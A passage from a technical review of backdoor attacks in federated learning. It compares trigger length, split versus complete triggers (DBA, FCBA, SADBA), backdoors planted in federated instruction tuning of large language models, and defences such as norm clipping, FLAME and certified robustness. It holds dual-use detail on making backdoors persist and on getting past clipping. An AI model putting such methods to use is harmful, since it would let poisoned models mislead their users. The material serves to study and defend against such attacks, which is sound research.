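On VGGFace2, which has larger photographs of faces, the trigger could change up to 1,600 of 16,384 pixels. Relaxing either limit raised the attack success rate on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, the optimised trigger exceeded a 90% success rate with only 50 pixels, while a random one needed about 200 for a similar rate. Twenty people who tried to pick the altered picture out of sets of five were right 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

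Gao and colleagues optimised their trigger against a clean model and then trained the victim centrally, so they did not test whether such a trigger survives in federated learning. A federated attacker has an advantage in designing the trigger because the server regularly sends out the current global model. But averaging and honest clients' training could still erase the model's response to such a faint pattern.

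### How sampling and honest training change the result

In a centralised run, poisoned examples stay in the training set and the model trains on them repeatedly. In federated learning, the model trains on them only when the server samples a client that holds them. Lian and colleagues therefore argue that the malicious updates the server receives matter more than the attacker's share of the clients.

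Between these updates, honest clients may change the weights on which the backdoor depends. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, show that this makes the length of a text trigger matter more. They attacked a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts and then let only honest clients train. The trigger was the beginning of an offensive sentence made of common words. The table shows how many rounds the backdoor lasted before its accuracy fell below 50%:

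| Trigger length | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 words | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| 2 words | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| 1 word | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |

Neurotoxin confines the attacker's changes to weights that honest clients rarely change much. A three-word trigger lasted more than twice as long as a one-word trigger with the ordinary attack, but the two lasted equally long with Neurotoxin. This suggests that shorter triggers are fragile mainly because honest training overwrites them.

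However, the experiment changes the difficulty of the attacker's task as well as the trigger's length. After a one-word trigger, the model has to supply the rest of the sentence itself, which is harder. The two-word trigger also had the shortest life under Neurotoxin, which suggests that differences of about 30 rounds could arise by chance.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues write that earlier attacks could not plant one-word triggers because honest updates almost always overwrite a single word's embedding. Yoo and Kwak succeeded with a one-word trigger on SST-2, but they chose a word that honest clients hardly ever use. How often honest clients use the trigger word may therefore matter more than the trigger's length.

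The closest centralised parallel is a user who downloads a backdoored language model and fine-tunes it on clean data. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) tested triggers of one to nine tokens in this setting and concluded that common phrases and sentences could also serve as triggers. But repeating the trigger more often in each poisoned training text made it less effective after fine-tuning, and the paper recommends one to three insertions. Similarly, using a stronger image trigger in training can make a faint one fail later.

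### Fine-tuning large language models

Federated training of large language models usually updates only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, and freezes the original weights. The word embeddings are typically frozen too, so an attacker could not edit a rare word's embedding directly. The adapters would have to learn the trigger instead, so a word's rarity might matter less.

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, found almost no difference between rare and common words. They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on question answering, with ten clients and 10% of the training data poisoned. All the clients were honest but had unknowingly collected poisoned examples.

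| Data set | Model | "Firstly" as trigger | Rare tokens as trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Vicuna | 94.46% | 95.10% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 2 | 99.51% | 98.21% |
| SimpleQuestions | Vicuna | 98.47% | 98.06% |
| SimpleQuestions | Llama 2 | 95.16% | 92.79% |

Frozen embeddings are one possible reason. Another is that the poisoned data were spread across the clients, so many updates reinforced the backdoor and few weakened it. A common word might be a less effective trigger if a single attacker had to maintain the backdoor against honest clients' updates.

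The ASR depended heavily on how many clients held poisoned data. When all ten did, poisoning 2% of the data gave an ASR above 70%. When only some did, at a fixed poisoning ratio of 10%, the ASR was below 1% with one affected client and above 60% with four. If the 10% refers to each affected client's own data, 4% of all the data was poisoned in the four-client case, twice as much as when the poisoned data was spread evenly across all ten, with no obvious gain in ASR. In centralised training, it would not matter who supplied the poisoned examples.

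Zhao and colleagues also measured how much of each global update pointed in the backdoor's direction. This signal rose quickly and peaked. It then faded because little is left to correct once the model has learned the trigger. At that point, updates from affected clients look much like clean ones. In Shokri Kalisa's work, the Euclidean distance between malicious and honest image updates followed a similar course.

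Larger language models also provide some evidence on the number of triggers. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, fine-tuned three models with ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and tested five kinds of attack. One used a single trigger, one a composite trigger and one multiple triggers. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), a defence tested against attacks of the same names, explains that a composite trigger works only if all its parts appear together, while each of the multiple triggers works alone. Without a defence, the ASR was:

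| Model | Attacker's aim | Single trigger | Composite trigger | Multiple triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | Negative tone | 70.7% | 92.0% | 52.5% |
| LLaMA | Refusal to answer | 50.0% | 91.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen | Negative tone | 51.5% | 36.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen | Refusal to answer | 45.3% | 85.2% | 44.1% |
| Mistral | Negative tone | 31.8% | 33.0% | 8.4% |
| Mistral | Refusal to answer | 21.1% | 36.1% | 22.3% |

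The composite trigger beat the single trigger in five of six cases, which agrees with Yoo and Kwak's finding that extra words help. Multiple independent triggers usually did worse than one, perhaps because the model had to learn several rules from the same poisoned data. The composite trigger also held up better when clients' data differed. In the negative-tone attack on LLaMA, the composite trigger's ASR stayed between 82% and 88% at every level of skew, while the multiple triggers' ASR fell from 50% with IID data to 6% with the most skewed data.

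The stronger trigger wasn't consistently easier to detect. In the same LLaMA task, FLAME rejected 31% of malicious updates for the composite trigger and 8% for the single trigger. FreqFed, which compares the frequency components of updates, rejected 1% for the composite trigger and 38% for the single trigger. Both defences rejected a larger share of honest updates than of malicious ones. Chen, Xu and colleagues explain that the malicious updates resembled one another while the honest ones were scattered, so the malicious updates looked like the normal group. Their own defence detects this excessive similarity and rejected at least 92.5% of malicious updates for each kind of attack.

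FreqFed did much better in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where it and Krum both kept the attack success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected. The clients in these experiments had IID data, so the honest clients' updates were probably more similar to each other.

The figures from Chen, Xu and colleagues need some caution because their models may not have worked well on ordinary text. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was about 256,000 with plain averaging, while a usable model normally scores in the tens or lower. A backdoor could behave differently in a model that people would deploy.

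## Does splitting a trigger among clients help the attacker?

Splitting a trigger helps the attacker much less than early studies suggested. Those studies compared one attacker who had the whole trigger to several attackers who each had a piece, and most of the reported advantage came from the extra attackers. When the number of attackers is the same, splitting can help or hurt, depending on where the pieces are and how long the attackers train.

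### The original attack

Xie and colleagues introduced the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) in 2020. Each of four attackers trained on only one white bar of the trigger, as in their size tests. At test time the attackers used all four bars together, a pattern that no client had in its training data.

They compared DBA with a "centralised attack", in which one malicious client trains on the complete trigger while the other clients train honestly. "Centralised" means that the trigger is in one piece. The attack still takes place in federated learning, so the training data remain spread across clients.

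In one experiment, each attacker sent a single scaled update. On MNIST, the four DBA attackers sent theirs in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and a lone attacker using the complete trigger sent one in round 18. After 50 rounds, DBA still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%, against 21% for the lone attacker. DBA also had the higher ASR on all four data sets when the attackers took part in every round.

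To make the comparison fair, Xie and colleagues kept DBA's total number of trigger pixels in the training data at 96% to 99% of the lone attacker's. But in the single-update experiment, DBA sent four malicious updates and the lone attacker sent one, so the gap between 89% and 21% could come from the split or from the three extra updates.

An appendix to the paper partly addresses this. Xie and colleagues let the lone attacker send as many updates as DBA, with proportionally fewer poisoned examples in each. The complete trigger then did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, while DBA did better on MNIST and the loan data. When they instead used a smaller part of the lone attacker's data for each update, DBA was more persistent on all three image data sets. They said the first test was not totally fair, because one client attacks repeatedly while each DBA attacker attacks once. That matters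 if the server keeps a record of each client's behaviour, but with plain averaging, four updates have the same effect whoever sends them.

### The same comparison in later work

Later studies often repeated the unequal comparison. For example, Xu and colleagues' graph experiments compared one client that used the complete trigger with several that used pieces of it.

Papers that cite this result can easily leave out this detail. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* describes the complete-trigger attack on graphs as one in which all malicious clients share the trigger, and says earlier work showed the split version to be more effective. But that earlier work used only one client for the complete trigger, so it doesn't show which version is more effective when equal numbers of attackers use each.

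Dao and colleagues used equal numbers for the split and complete triggers, and the split trigger was less effective. They made 10% of clients malicious, let the server sample clients at random, and gave the assembled trigger as many pixels as the complete one. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 37.8% for the split trigger and 58.2% for the complete one. On FEMNIST, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%, respectively.

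They attribute this to random sampling, which means the attackers rarely take part in the same round. When they put the attackers in the same rounds, as in the original DBA experiments, DBA's ASR and persistence improved. Another possible reason is that each poisoned image contained only a piece of the trigger, and small triggers are harder to learn.

### Separating the split from the extra attackers

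In November 2026, Lian and colleagues published a review of nineteen studies of attacks by several clients, together with experiments designed to separate the two effects. None of the nineteen studies had compared a split trigger with a complete trigger used by the same attackers. The new experiments added this missing comparison. The table gives each quantity relative to four attackers with the complete trigger:

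| Attackers | Trigger in each poisoned image | Malicious updates | Poisoned images | Total trigger pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Complete | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Four | Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four | One piece | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Four | Complete, but in fewer images | 1 | 1/4 | about 1/4 |

Comparing one attacker with four, each using the complete trigger, measures the effect of adding attackers. Comparing those four with the same four using one piece each measures the effect of splitting the trigger.

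The table includes two versions of the complete trigger for four attackers because there are two reasonable ways to match it with the split trigger. Suppose the four attackers together poison 1,000 images with a 24-pixel trigger, which puts 24,000 trigger pixels in the training data. If they split the trigger and poison the same 1,000 images, each image contains 6 trigger pixels and the total falls to 6,000. Lian and colleagues call this comparison update-matched because the number of malicious updates, the number of poisoned images and the updates' weight in the average are all equal. Their pixel-matched comparison keeps the updates and total trigger pixels equal, which here means adding the complete trigger to only 250 images. A comparison can't be both update-matched and pixel-matched, because each piece has fewer pixels than the complete trigger.

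All versions of an experiment used the same clients, data and sampling sequence. There were 100 clients with non-IID data, and the server sampled ten per round. In the main setting, the server sampled attackers like any other client for 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds of honest training. The attackers did not scale their updates. Including supplementary tests, the study included 875 training runs on nine combinations of data set and model.

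The next table shows part of the results for DBA's usual trigger, four bars close together in the top left corner. The comparison is update-matched. Each cell gives the ASR of the whole trigger at the end of the attack and after 100 honest rounds:

| Data set and model | One attacker, complete trigger | Four attackers, complete trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% → 17.2% | 87.0% → 53.2% | 86.4% → 43.6% |
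| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% → 23.7% | 81.1% → 60.8% | 75.4% → 44.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected network | 63.9% → 62.3% | 97.8% → 96.1% | 99.4% → 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 29.9% → 19.0% | 94.4% → 79.3% | 40.6% → 25.3% |

Adding attackers raised the ASR in every setting and with every random seed. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, and the largest gains came from tests with fourteen attackers instead of four. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points in the settings where Lian and colleagues tuned training equally for both versions.

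That condition excludes some much larger losses, such as the fall from 94.4% to 40.6% on the small convolutional network. The attackers there trained for two passes over their data, which were just enough for the complete trigger but often too few for the pieces. With six passes, the best number for both versions, the split trigger scored 0.8 points higher at the end of the attack and 4.9 points higher after 100 honest rounds. Dao and colleagues also used a small convolutional network on FEMNIST, so too little local training might explain why their split trigger failed almost completely.

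For a similar reason, the reported effect of adding attackers may be somewhat too large. Lian and colleagues chose the amount of training that suited four attackers and did not retune it for the lone attacker.

### What the linear calculation predicts

The linear calculation from earlier gives much the same picture. A trigger of 16 elements, each of size 0.5, needed a weight change of length 3 to raise the target's score by 6. If four attackers each take four of the elements, each has a trigger with half the norm and needs a change of length 6. The table shows what remains after the server averages ten equally weighted updates:

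| Attackers | Length of each malicious change | Rise in score for the whole trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, complete trigger | 3 | 0.6 |
| Four, complete trigger | 3 | 2.4 |
| Four, one piece each | 6 | 2.4 |

Four attackers achieve four times as much as one whether or not they split the trigger, because the averaged weights are identical either way. But an attacker with only a piece has to change its weights twice as much, which explains why pieces need more local training. This also suggests that splitting should make each update more abnormal, contrary to the idea that small pieces are stealthier. However, the filters that Lian and colleagues tested caught split and complete triggers at broadly similar rates.

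### Repeating the original experiment

Lian and colleagues also repeated DBA's single-update experiment on CIFAR-10, with one scaled injection in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. Every version had an ASR of 90% to 98% after the last injection, so the differences are in persistence. After 100 honest rounds:

- Four attackers with one piece each retained 8.5 points more than one attacker who injected once. This reproduces the advantage that Xie and colleagues reported.
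- Four attackers with the complete trigger retained 22.8 points more than one attacker who injected once.
- One attacker who injected the complete trigger four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers who each injected it once.

The split version retained 12.8 points less than four attackers with the complete trigger, so it must have retained about 7 points less than the lone attacker who injected four times. On this data set, therefore, DBA's advantage came from sending four updates, and splitting the trigger reduced that advantage.

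This agrees with the CIFAR-10 result in DBA's own appendix, where the complete trigger did better once the lone attacker could inject as often as DBA's attackers. However, the well-known figures of 89% and 21% are for MNIST, where DBA did better in the same appendix test. Lian and colleagues did not repeat the scaled experiment on MNIST, so splitting may have helped there. They also kept their own learning rates, which were lower than DBA's.

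### What the model learns from the pieces

If the attackers train on pieces of the trigger, the model might learn to respond only when all the pieces are present, or it might learn each piece as a separate trigger. Lian and colleagues tested this by measuring the attack success rate for all fifteen combinations of the four pieces.

The pieces mostly became separate triggers, and no model needed all four to activate the backdoor. The best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the whole trigger's ASR after split training, compared with 19% after training on the complete trigger. One piece alone had an ASR of at least 80% in 19 of the 60 split-trained models, compared with none of the models trained on the complete trigger.

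The linear example suggests why. If attackers who each hold one piece of the trigger take part often enough, each trains until its piece alone raises the score by 6, so the four pieces together raise it by 24. Attackers who share the complete trigger can stop when the four pieces together raise the score by 6, so each piece adds only 1.5.

In Xie and colleagues' example images of handwritten digits, however, no single piece changed the model's prediction. They concluded that the whole trigger can succeed even when some pieces do not. The examples came from a model only a few rounds into the attack, when the pieces may not yet have worked on their own. But Xie and colleagues also saw no later rise in the pieces' success on MNIST or Tiny ImageNet, so the two studies do disagree.

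If a single piece can activate the backdoor, splitting affects how visible the trigger is in the input as well as attack success. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could train on all four pieces and use only one at test time, which alters 6 pixels instead of 24. With ResNet-18, the best piece reached a median of 88% of the whole trigger's ASR. This may not be a benefit of splitting, though, because four attackers who all trained on the same six-pixel piece might do as well or better. Lian and colleagues did not test that.

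DBA is a standard test for defences, but a defence could pass it by blocking the full trigger while a single piece still works. Lian and colleagues examined fifteen peer-reviewed papers that use DBA as a comparison, eleven on defences and four on attacks, and none measured the ASR of single pieces. In their own repair tests, Lian and colleagues found no surviving piece, but they tried only three repairs.

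### Compact and separated pieces

DBA's bars are normally only two or three pixels apart. Lian and colleagues also placed the same bars in the four corners of the image. The table shows how many percentage points splitting added to or took from the ASR of four attackers, again with update matching:

| Data set and model | Compact, end of attack | Compact, 100 rounds later | Corners, end of attack | Corners, 100 rounds later |
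| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6 | −9.6 | +7.1 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7 | −16.5 | +5.8 | +10.0 |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −1.2 | −7.0 | +6.8 | +18.5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), ResNet-18 | −1.2 | −1.3 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | −53.8 | −54.0 | −62.9 | −48.4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | −56.1 | −38.3 | −63.0 | −35.1 |

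In the first four rows, splitting the trigger hurt the attacker on average in the compact layout and helped in the corners, where the split trigger did better with every seed. The small convolutional networks are an exception, but the attackers in those runs trained for only two passes. More training removed the disadvantage in the compact layout, and nobody has checked whether it would do the same in the corners.

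On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, moving the pieces to the corners raised the split trigger's ASR after 100 honest rounds by 28.5 points, but the complete trigger's by only 2.3. Both layouts have the same number of trigger pixels at the same brightness, so the trigger's $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms barely change, if at all. A limit on any of these norms would therefore not distinguish the two layouts.

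Xie and colleagues had found that DBA did poorly when the trigger pieces were in the corners. They scaled the updates and injected each piece once, whereas in Lian and colleagues' corner tests, the attackers took part repeatedly without scaling. Repeated participation gives the model time to learn each piece separately, which might matter more when convolutional layers can't easily combine the pieces.

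It is unclear why corners help. The pieces are further apart there, but also closer to the edges of the image and further from the object. With the bars eight pixels apart, splitting gained 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds, a gain between those for the compact and corner layouts. This suggests that distance between the pieces matters, though changing the spacing also changed where some of the bars were in the image.

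### Making sure every piece reaches the model

Splitting a trigger among clients adds the risk that the server never samples the client holding one of the pieces. Suppose four attackers hold one piece each, every client has a 10% chance of selection per round, and the attack lasts ten rounds. Each attacker then has about a 65% chance of taking part at least once, so the chance that all four pieces reach the server is only about 18%. If all four attackers have the complete trigger instead, the chance that at least one takes part is over 98%.

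Attackers can reduce this risk by giving some clients several pieces. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the full combination backdoor attack (FCBA), which gives each malicious client a different combination of pieces and uses every combination except the empty one and the full trigger. With four pieces there are four single pieces, six pairs and four triples, so FCBA needs fourteen malicious clients, and if one is lost, other clients still hold each of its pieces.

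Their stated aim was persistence. The table gives the ASR 120 rounds after the attack:

| Data set | FCBA | DBA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.52% | 64.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.52% | 70.72% |
| GTSRB | 57.78% | 0.95% |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues equalised the total number of trigger pixels, as DBA's creators had done. On MNIST, for example, FCBA's attackers poisoned 3 images in each batch of 64 and DBA's poisoned 21. But FCBA sent fourteen scaled updates and DBA sent four. In an appendix, they spread DBA's poisoned pixels over fourteen rounds and found that this alone made DBA more persistent. Combining trigger pieces also helped, but the effect of using fourteen different clients was uncertain.

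Lian and colleagues measured the benefit of the combinations with fourteen attackers in each version and no scaling:

| Comparison | CIFAR-10, end of attack | CIFAR-10, 100 rounds later | Fashion-MNIST, end of attack | Fashion-MNIST, 100 rounds later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourteen attackers instead of one, complete trigger | +48.7 | +58.2 | +74.5 | +83.4 |
| FCBA's combinations instead of the complete trigger | +1.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 | +1.9 |

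FCBA's way of dividing the trigger therefore helped with every seed, but much less than the additional attackers did. Overlap also helped when four attackers each had two neighbouring pieces of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, they retained 10 to 14 points more after 100 honest rounds than attackers with one piece each. They retained about as much as attackers with the complete trigger, although each poisoned image had half as many trigger pixels as with the complete trigger.

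FCBA becomes impractical as the number of pieces grows. With $m$ pieces it needs $2^m - 2$ malicious clients, so nine pieces require 510. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by spreading the combinations evenly over however many clients the attacker controls. The attack can therefore be set up with a single malicious client, though it may need more to succeed.

On Fashion-MNIST with four pieces, SADBA had an ASR of 49.08% after 50 rounds, compared with 30.83% for FCBA. But SADBA also chooses which images to poison and where to place the trigger in each, and it adjusts the attackers' training, so the gain may have little to do with how it distributes the pieces. Feng and colleagues also found that splitting the trigger into more pieces improved the attack in a large network. They attribute this to the larger share of malicious clients that more pieces usually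 require, which is again an effect of adding attackers.

### Limits of the evidence and a reporting checklist

Lian and colleagues tested only patch triggers in image classification with plain averaging. Word, graph and optimised triggers could behave differently. Each configuration was run with only five seeds, so even when all five show an effect in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

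They also added 365 of the 875 runs after they knew the main results, and describe these as exploratory. These runs include the corner layouts, the repeat of DBA's experiment, the tests with fourteen attackers and the extra local training. The finding that corner pieces help depends on them, so it needs an independent test. More attackers helped throughout the main experiment, so that finding doesn't depend on the added runs.

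Lian and colleagues propose a checklist for future evaluations. In short, researchers should:

- compare a split trigger with a complete trigger in the same layout and with the same attackers, and state whether they matched updates or pixels;
- report the ASR of single pieces and smaller combinations, for defences as well as attacks;
- state where the pieces are and how long the attackers train locally;
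- report how many attackers actually took part in each round, and the ASR and clean accuracy after a period of honest training;
- include strong attacks by a single client, and give the result for each seed, because a split trigger often either works well or fails completely;
- report the acceptance rate of malicious updates when testing a defence.

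## How much does norm clipping prevent?

Norm clipping stops an attacker who depends on a single very large update. It does much less against attackers who take part repeatedly and keep each update within the bound. Clipping also prevents more when the trigger is faint, because a clipped update then does less to implant the backdoor.

### The clipping rule

The server chooses a bound $M$ and then, in each round:

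1. measures the length $\|\Delta_i\|$ of each client's update;
2. divides the update by $\max(1, \|\Delta_i\|/M)$;
3. averages the results and adds the average to the global model.

With $M = 4$, the server divides an update of length 10 by 2.5, which shortens it to 4 without changing its direction. It divides an update of length 3 by 1, which leaves it unchanged. Clipping never rejects an update, so the acceptance rate is always 100% and doesn't measure how well the defence works.

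In the version with noise, the server also adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. This can drown out small changes to the weights, including any part of the backdoor that remains after clipping.

Norm clipping limits the size of an attacker's update but not the size of the trigger. The server never sees the trigger, so the attacker can make it as large or bright as they like. In the linear example, a weight change can raise a triggered input's score by at most the norm of the change times the norm of the trigger, so clipping hurts attackers with faint triggers most.

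### A bound on updates sets a minimum trigger strength

Suppose the server averages updates from ten equally weighted clients, one of them malicious in every round, and clips each update to a maximum norm of $M = 1$. The attacker has to raise the target's score by 6 and uses the whole update for the backdoor. With a trigger of norm 1, the score rises by at most $1 \times 1/10 = 0.1$ per round, so the attack takes at least 60 rounds. Doubling the trigger's norm raises the limit to 0.2 per round and cuts the minimum to 30 rounds. Multiplying the update by ten or a hundred no longer helps, because the server scales it back to norm 1.

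In a neural network, honest training would also wear the backdoor down. Suppose that it erases 2% of the backdoor's effect in each round. The effect then levels off where the attacker's gain equals the loss:

| Trigger norm | Gain per round | Rounds needed without erasure | Level reached with 2% erasure | Rounds needed with 2% erasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 60 | 5 | never succeeds |
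| 2 | 0.2 | 30 | 10 | 46 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 15 | 20 | 18 |

With a trigger of norm 1, the attack levels off at 5 and fails, however long the attacker continues. In this example, an attack can succeed only if the trigger's norm exceeds 1.2. If each trigger element has size 0.5, the attacker needs at least six elements. Halving the clipping bound $M$ to 0.5 raises the minimum norm to 2.4, which requires 24 elements, four times as many.

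More attackers lower the minimum norm further. With two in every round, a norm just above 0.6 is enough, so the bound guarantees little unless the server also knows roughly how many malicious clients take part.

### The 2019 tests

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested clipping against the scaled attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. They trained a small network on handwritten digits from 3,383 people and sampled 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain people's sevens as ones. The attacker added no pattern to the images, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens.

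In the experiments, the attacker is assumed to know the norm bound $M$ and never exceed it, even after scaling. Against such an attacker, discarding updates longer than $M$ works no better than clipping them. With one attacker in every round, a bound of 3 largely stopped the attack and had almost no effect on clean accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the server rarely clipped one. A bound of 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but adding a little noise weakened the attack considerably.

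Sun and colleagues cautioned that their attack might not be the best one possible within the bound, even though these results made clipping look like a simple and sufficient defence. They added that an attacker who expects to take part in many rounds might do better. Apart from clipping, the attack was hard because averaging over 30 clients diluted each malicious update and honest clients could train on the examples the attacker was targeting.

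Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied directly in *Attack of the Tails* (2020), showing that attackers can get past clipping by keeping their local model close to the global one throughout training. Their backdoors used rare natural inputs that few honest clients have, so honest training is less likely to correct the model's behavior on them.

### One long update or many short ones

Dao and colleagues tested clipping against both kinds of attack. In one, all the malicious clients took part in a single round and scaled their updates. In the other, the server sampled malicious clients at random for 300 rounds and they did not scale. Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence and then with clipping:

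| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One round, scaled, complete trigger | 99.4% → 0.0% | 87.6% → 0.5% |
| Repeated, unscaled, complete trigger | 58.2% → 48.9% | 65.2% → 66.9% |
| Repeated, unscaled, split trigger | 37.8% → 9.5% | 0.2% → 0.2% |

Clipping eliminated the one-round attack but barely affected the repeated attack with the complete trigger. When attackers don't scale their updates, those updates are often no larger than honest ones, so the server has little to clip. On CIFAR-10, clipping weakened the split-trigger attack much more than the complete-trigger attack, as the linear calculation predicts, because each piece of the trigger needs a larger weight change.

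Lian and colleagues tested clipping with noise in their comparison of split and complete triggers, with four attackers in every case. The table shows the ASR at the end of the attack, again without and then with the defence:

| Data set and model | Complete trigger | Two of the four pieces each | One piece each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.0% → 71.5% | 88.4% → 70.6% | 86.4% → 60.7% |
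| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 94.4% → 66.2% | 94.3% → 11.8% | 40.6% → 2.2% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 92.0% → 0.4% | 78.8% → 0.2% | 36.0% → 0.1% |

The gap between 66.2% and 2.2% on Fashion-MNIST is easy to overinterpret, because the split trigger often failed there even without a defence. Across two attack schedules, five of ten models ended with an ASR below 80%. Longer local training fixed this, but Lian and colleagues didn't repeat the defended runs with it.

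The results for attackers with two pieces each are cleaner evidence. On Fashion-MNIST without a defence, their attack and the complete trigger both succeeded about 94% of the time. With clipping and noise, their success rate fell to 11.8%, while the complete trigger's fell to 66.2%. The defence therefore seems to weaken attacks more when each poisoned image contains a smaller trigger. On CIFAR-10, however, the two success rates fell by about the same amount. The defended experiments also always combined clipping with noise, so they can't show which of the two caused the drops.

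The same defence nearly eliminated every version of the attack on MNIST but left most of it intact on CIFAR-10. Results on handwritten digits, such as the 2019 result, are therefore weak evidence of how well the defence works on photographs.

### Attackers who use the whole allowance

An attacker who knows the bound can make every update exactly as long as the server allows. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such an attacker in *Hammer and Anvil*, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One malicious client among 20 reached an ASR of 90.5% despite clipping, compared with 99.6% without a defence. With eight malicious clients, the ASR under clipping was almost 100%. They found that any bound small enough to stop even a single attacker would greatly reduce clean accuracy.

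This is a worst case, because the attacker knows the defence, its settings and all the honest updates before sending anything. Against clipping, though, knowing the bound is enough, and an attacker could probably estimate it from the lengths of the updates their own clients produce when training honestly.

Norm clipping limits long updates but lets short ones through. Fine-tuning the global model on a small clean data set has the opposite weakness, because it removes weakly planted backdoors but can't remove strong ones without damaging the model. Fenaux and colleagues therefore recommend combining a defence of each kind, and their three best combinations withstood every attack they tried. But the server then needs its own clean data, 2,000 images in most of their tests, and many federated systems are designed so that the server doesn't need to hold any.

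### Choosing the bound

If the norm bound $M$ is too high, the attacker can still send large updates. If it is too low, the server shortens honest updates and the model learns slowly or badly. Sun and colleagues gave no method for finding a good value. Honest updates also tend to shrink as training converges, so a fixed bound that is tight at first may be loose later.

Defences usually reset the clipping bound in every round to the median length of the updates received. *SABRE-FL* (2025) uses this rule for the clipping defence it compares itself with, and *TrojanDam* (2025) includes it as one part of a larger defence. If more than half of the updates are honest, the median length can't exceed that of the longest honest update, but a single long malicious update can push the average above it. For example, with nine honest updates of length 1 and one malicious update of length 51, the median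 is 1 and the average is 6. Shokri Kalisa's experiments used the average, which probably mattered little because the attacker there did not scale up its updates.

Lian and colleagues instead used a fixed median taken from honest updates over 300 rounds without an attack. A real server can't be sure that any of its rounds are free of attackers.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) computes the median length of the updates under encryption, so the server can clip them without reading them. To save computation, it estimates each length from a compressed version of the update. It also uses a stricter bound, the length of the shortest update received, which makes all the updates equally long so that no client can gain influence by sending a longer one. On its own, this bound would let one client nearly halt training by sending a very short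 update.

Clipping is easier to combine with secure aggregation than most defences, because the server only needs to know that each update's norm is within the limit. A client can prove this cryptographically without revealing the update. Sun and colleagues called efficient proofs of this kind an open research problem in 2019, but Fenaux and colleagues consider them practical.

### What clipping costs honest clients

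The cost to clean accuracy is usually small. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, clipping reduced it from 74.8% to 73.3% with no attackers present.

Noise can lower accuracy much more. Lian and colleagues used a noise level of 0.0005 on CIFAR-10, which lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. In an earlier calibration run, a level of 0.001 lowered it by 19.9 points with ResNet-18 and 35.9 points with VGG-11. They later corrected an error in how their defences handled some of the model's internal statistics, so the error may have caused part of that loss. But even small noise adds up in a large model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on each of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights produces a random change of length 3.3.

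Clipping can also reduce accuracy for unusual clients without noticeably changing the average. Suppose nine honest clients send updates of length 1, and a tenth sends one of length 4 because its owner's handwriting is unlike anyone else's. With a bound of $M = 1$, the tenth client loses three quarters of its influence, and the model learns less about that handwriting. Setting the bound to the median update length shortens nearly half of all updates, even when every client is honest.

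Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues raised a similar objection, that defences which filter out suspicious updates can also exclude honest clients with unusual data. *FedSurrogate* (2026) warns that the model loses useful information when a defence wrongly flags an honest client. Clipping is gentler than exclusion because it lets unusual clients keep some influence, but it lets attackers keep some too.

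### What a certificate guarantees

Experiments can only show that a defence withstood the attacks someone tried. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within stated limits. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, gave the first general one for backdoors in federated learning, using clipping and noise in a different way:

1. In each round, the server averages the updates as usual.
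2. It clips the global model's whole weight vector to a length $\rho$, instead of clipping each update.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to the weights and sends the noisy model to the clients.
4. After training, it makes 1,000 copies of the final model, each with different noise, and lets them vote on the label of every input.

The method calculates a certified radius for each input. If the $L_2$ norm of the trigger is below that radius, the vote gives the same label as it would have if the attackers had trained on clean data. This also holds for an input that contains the trigger, so the backdoor can't change the prediction. The label can still be wrong, for example if the trigger would fool a clean model too.

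When $R$ identical attackers strike together in one round, the radius is approximately

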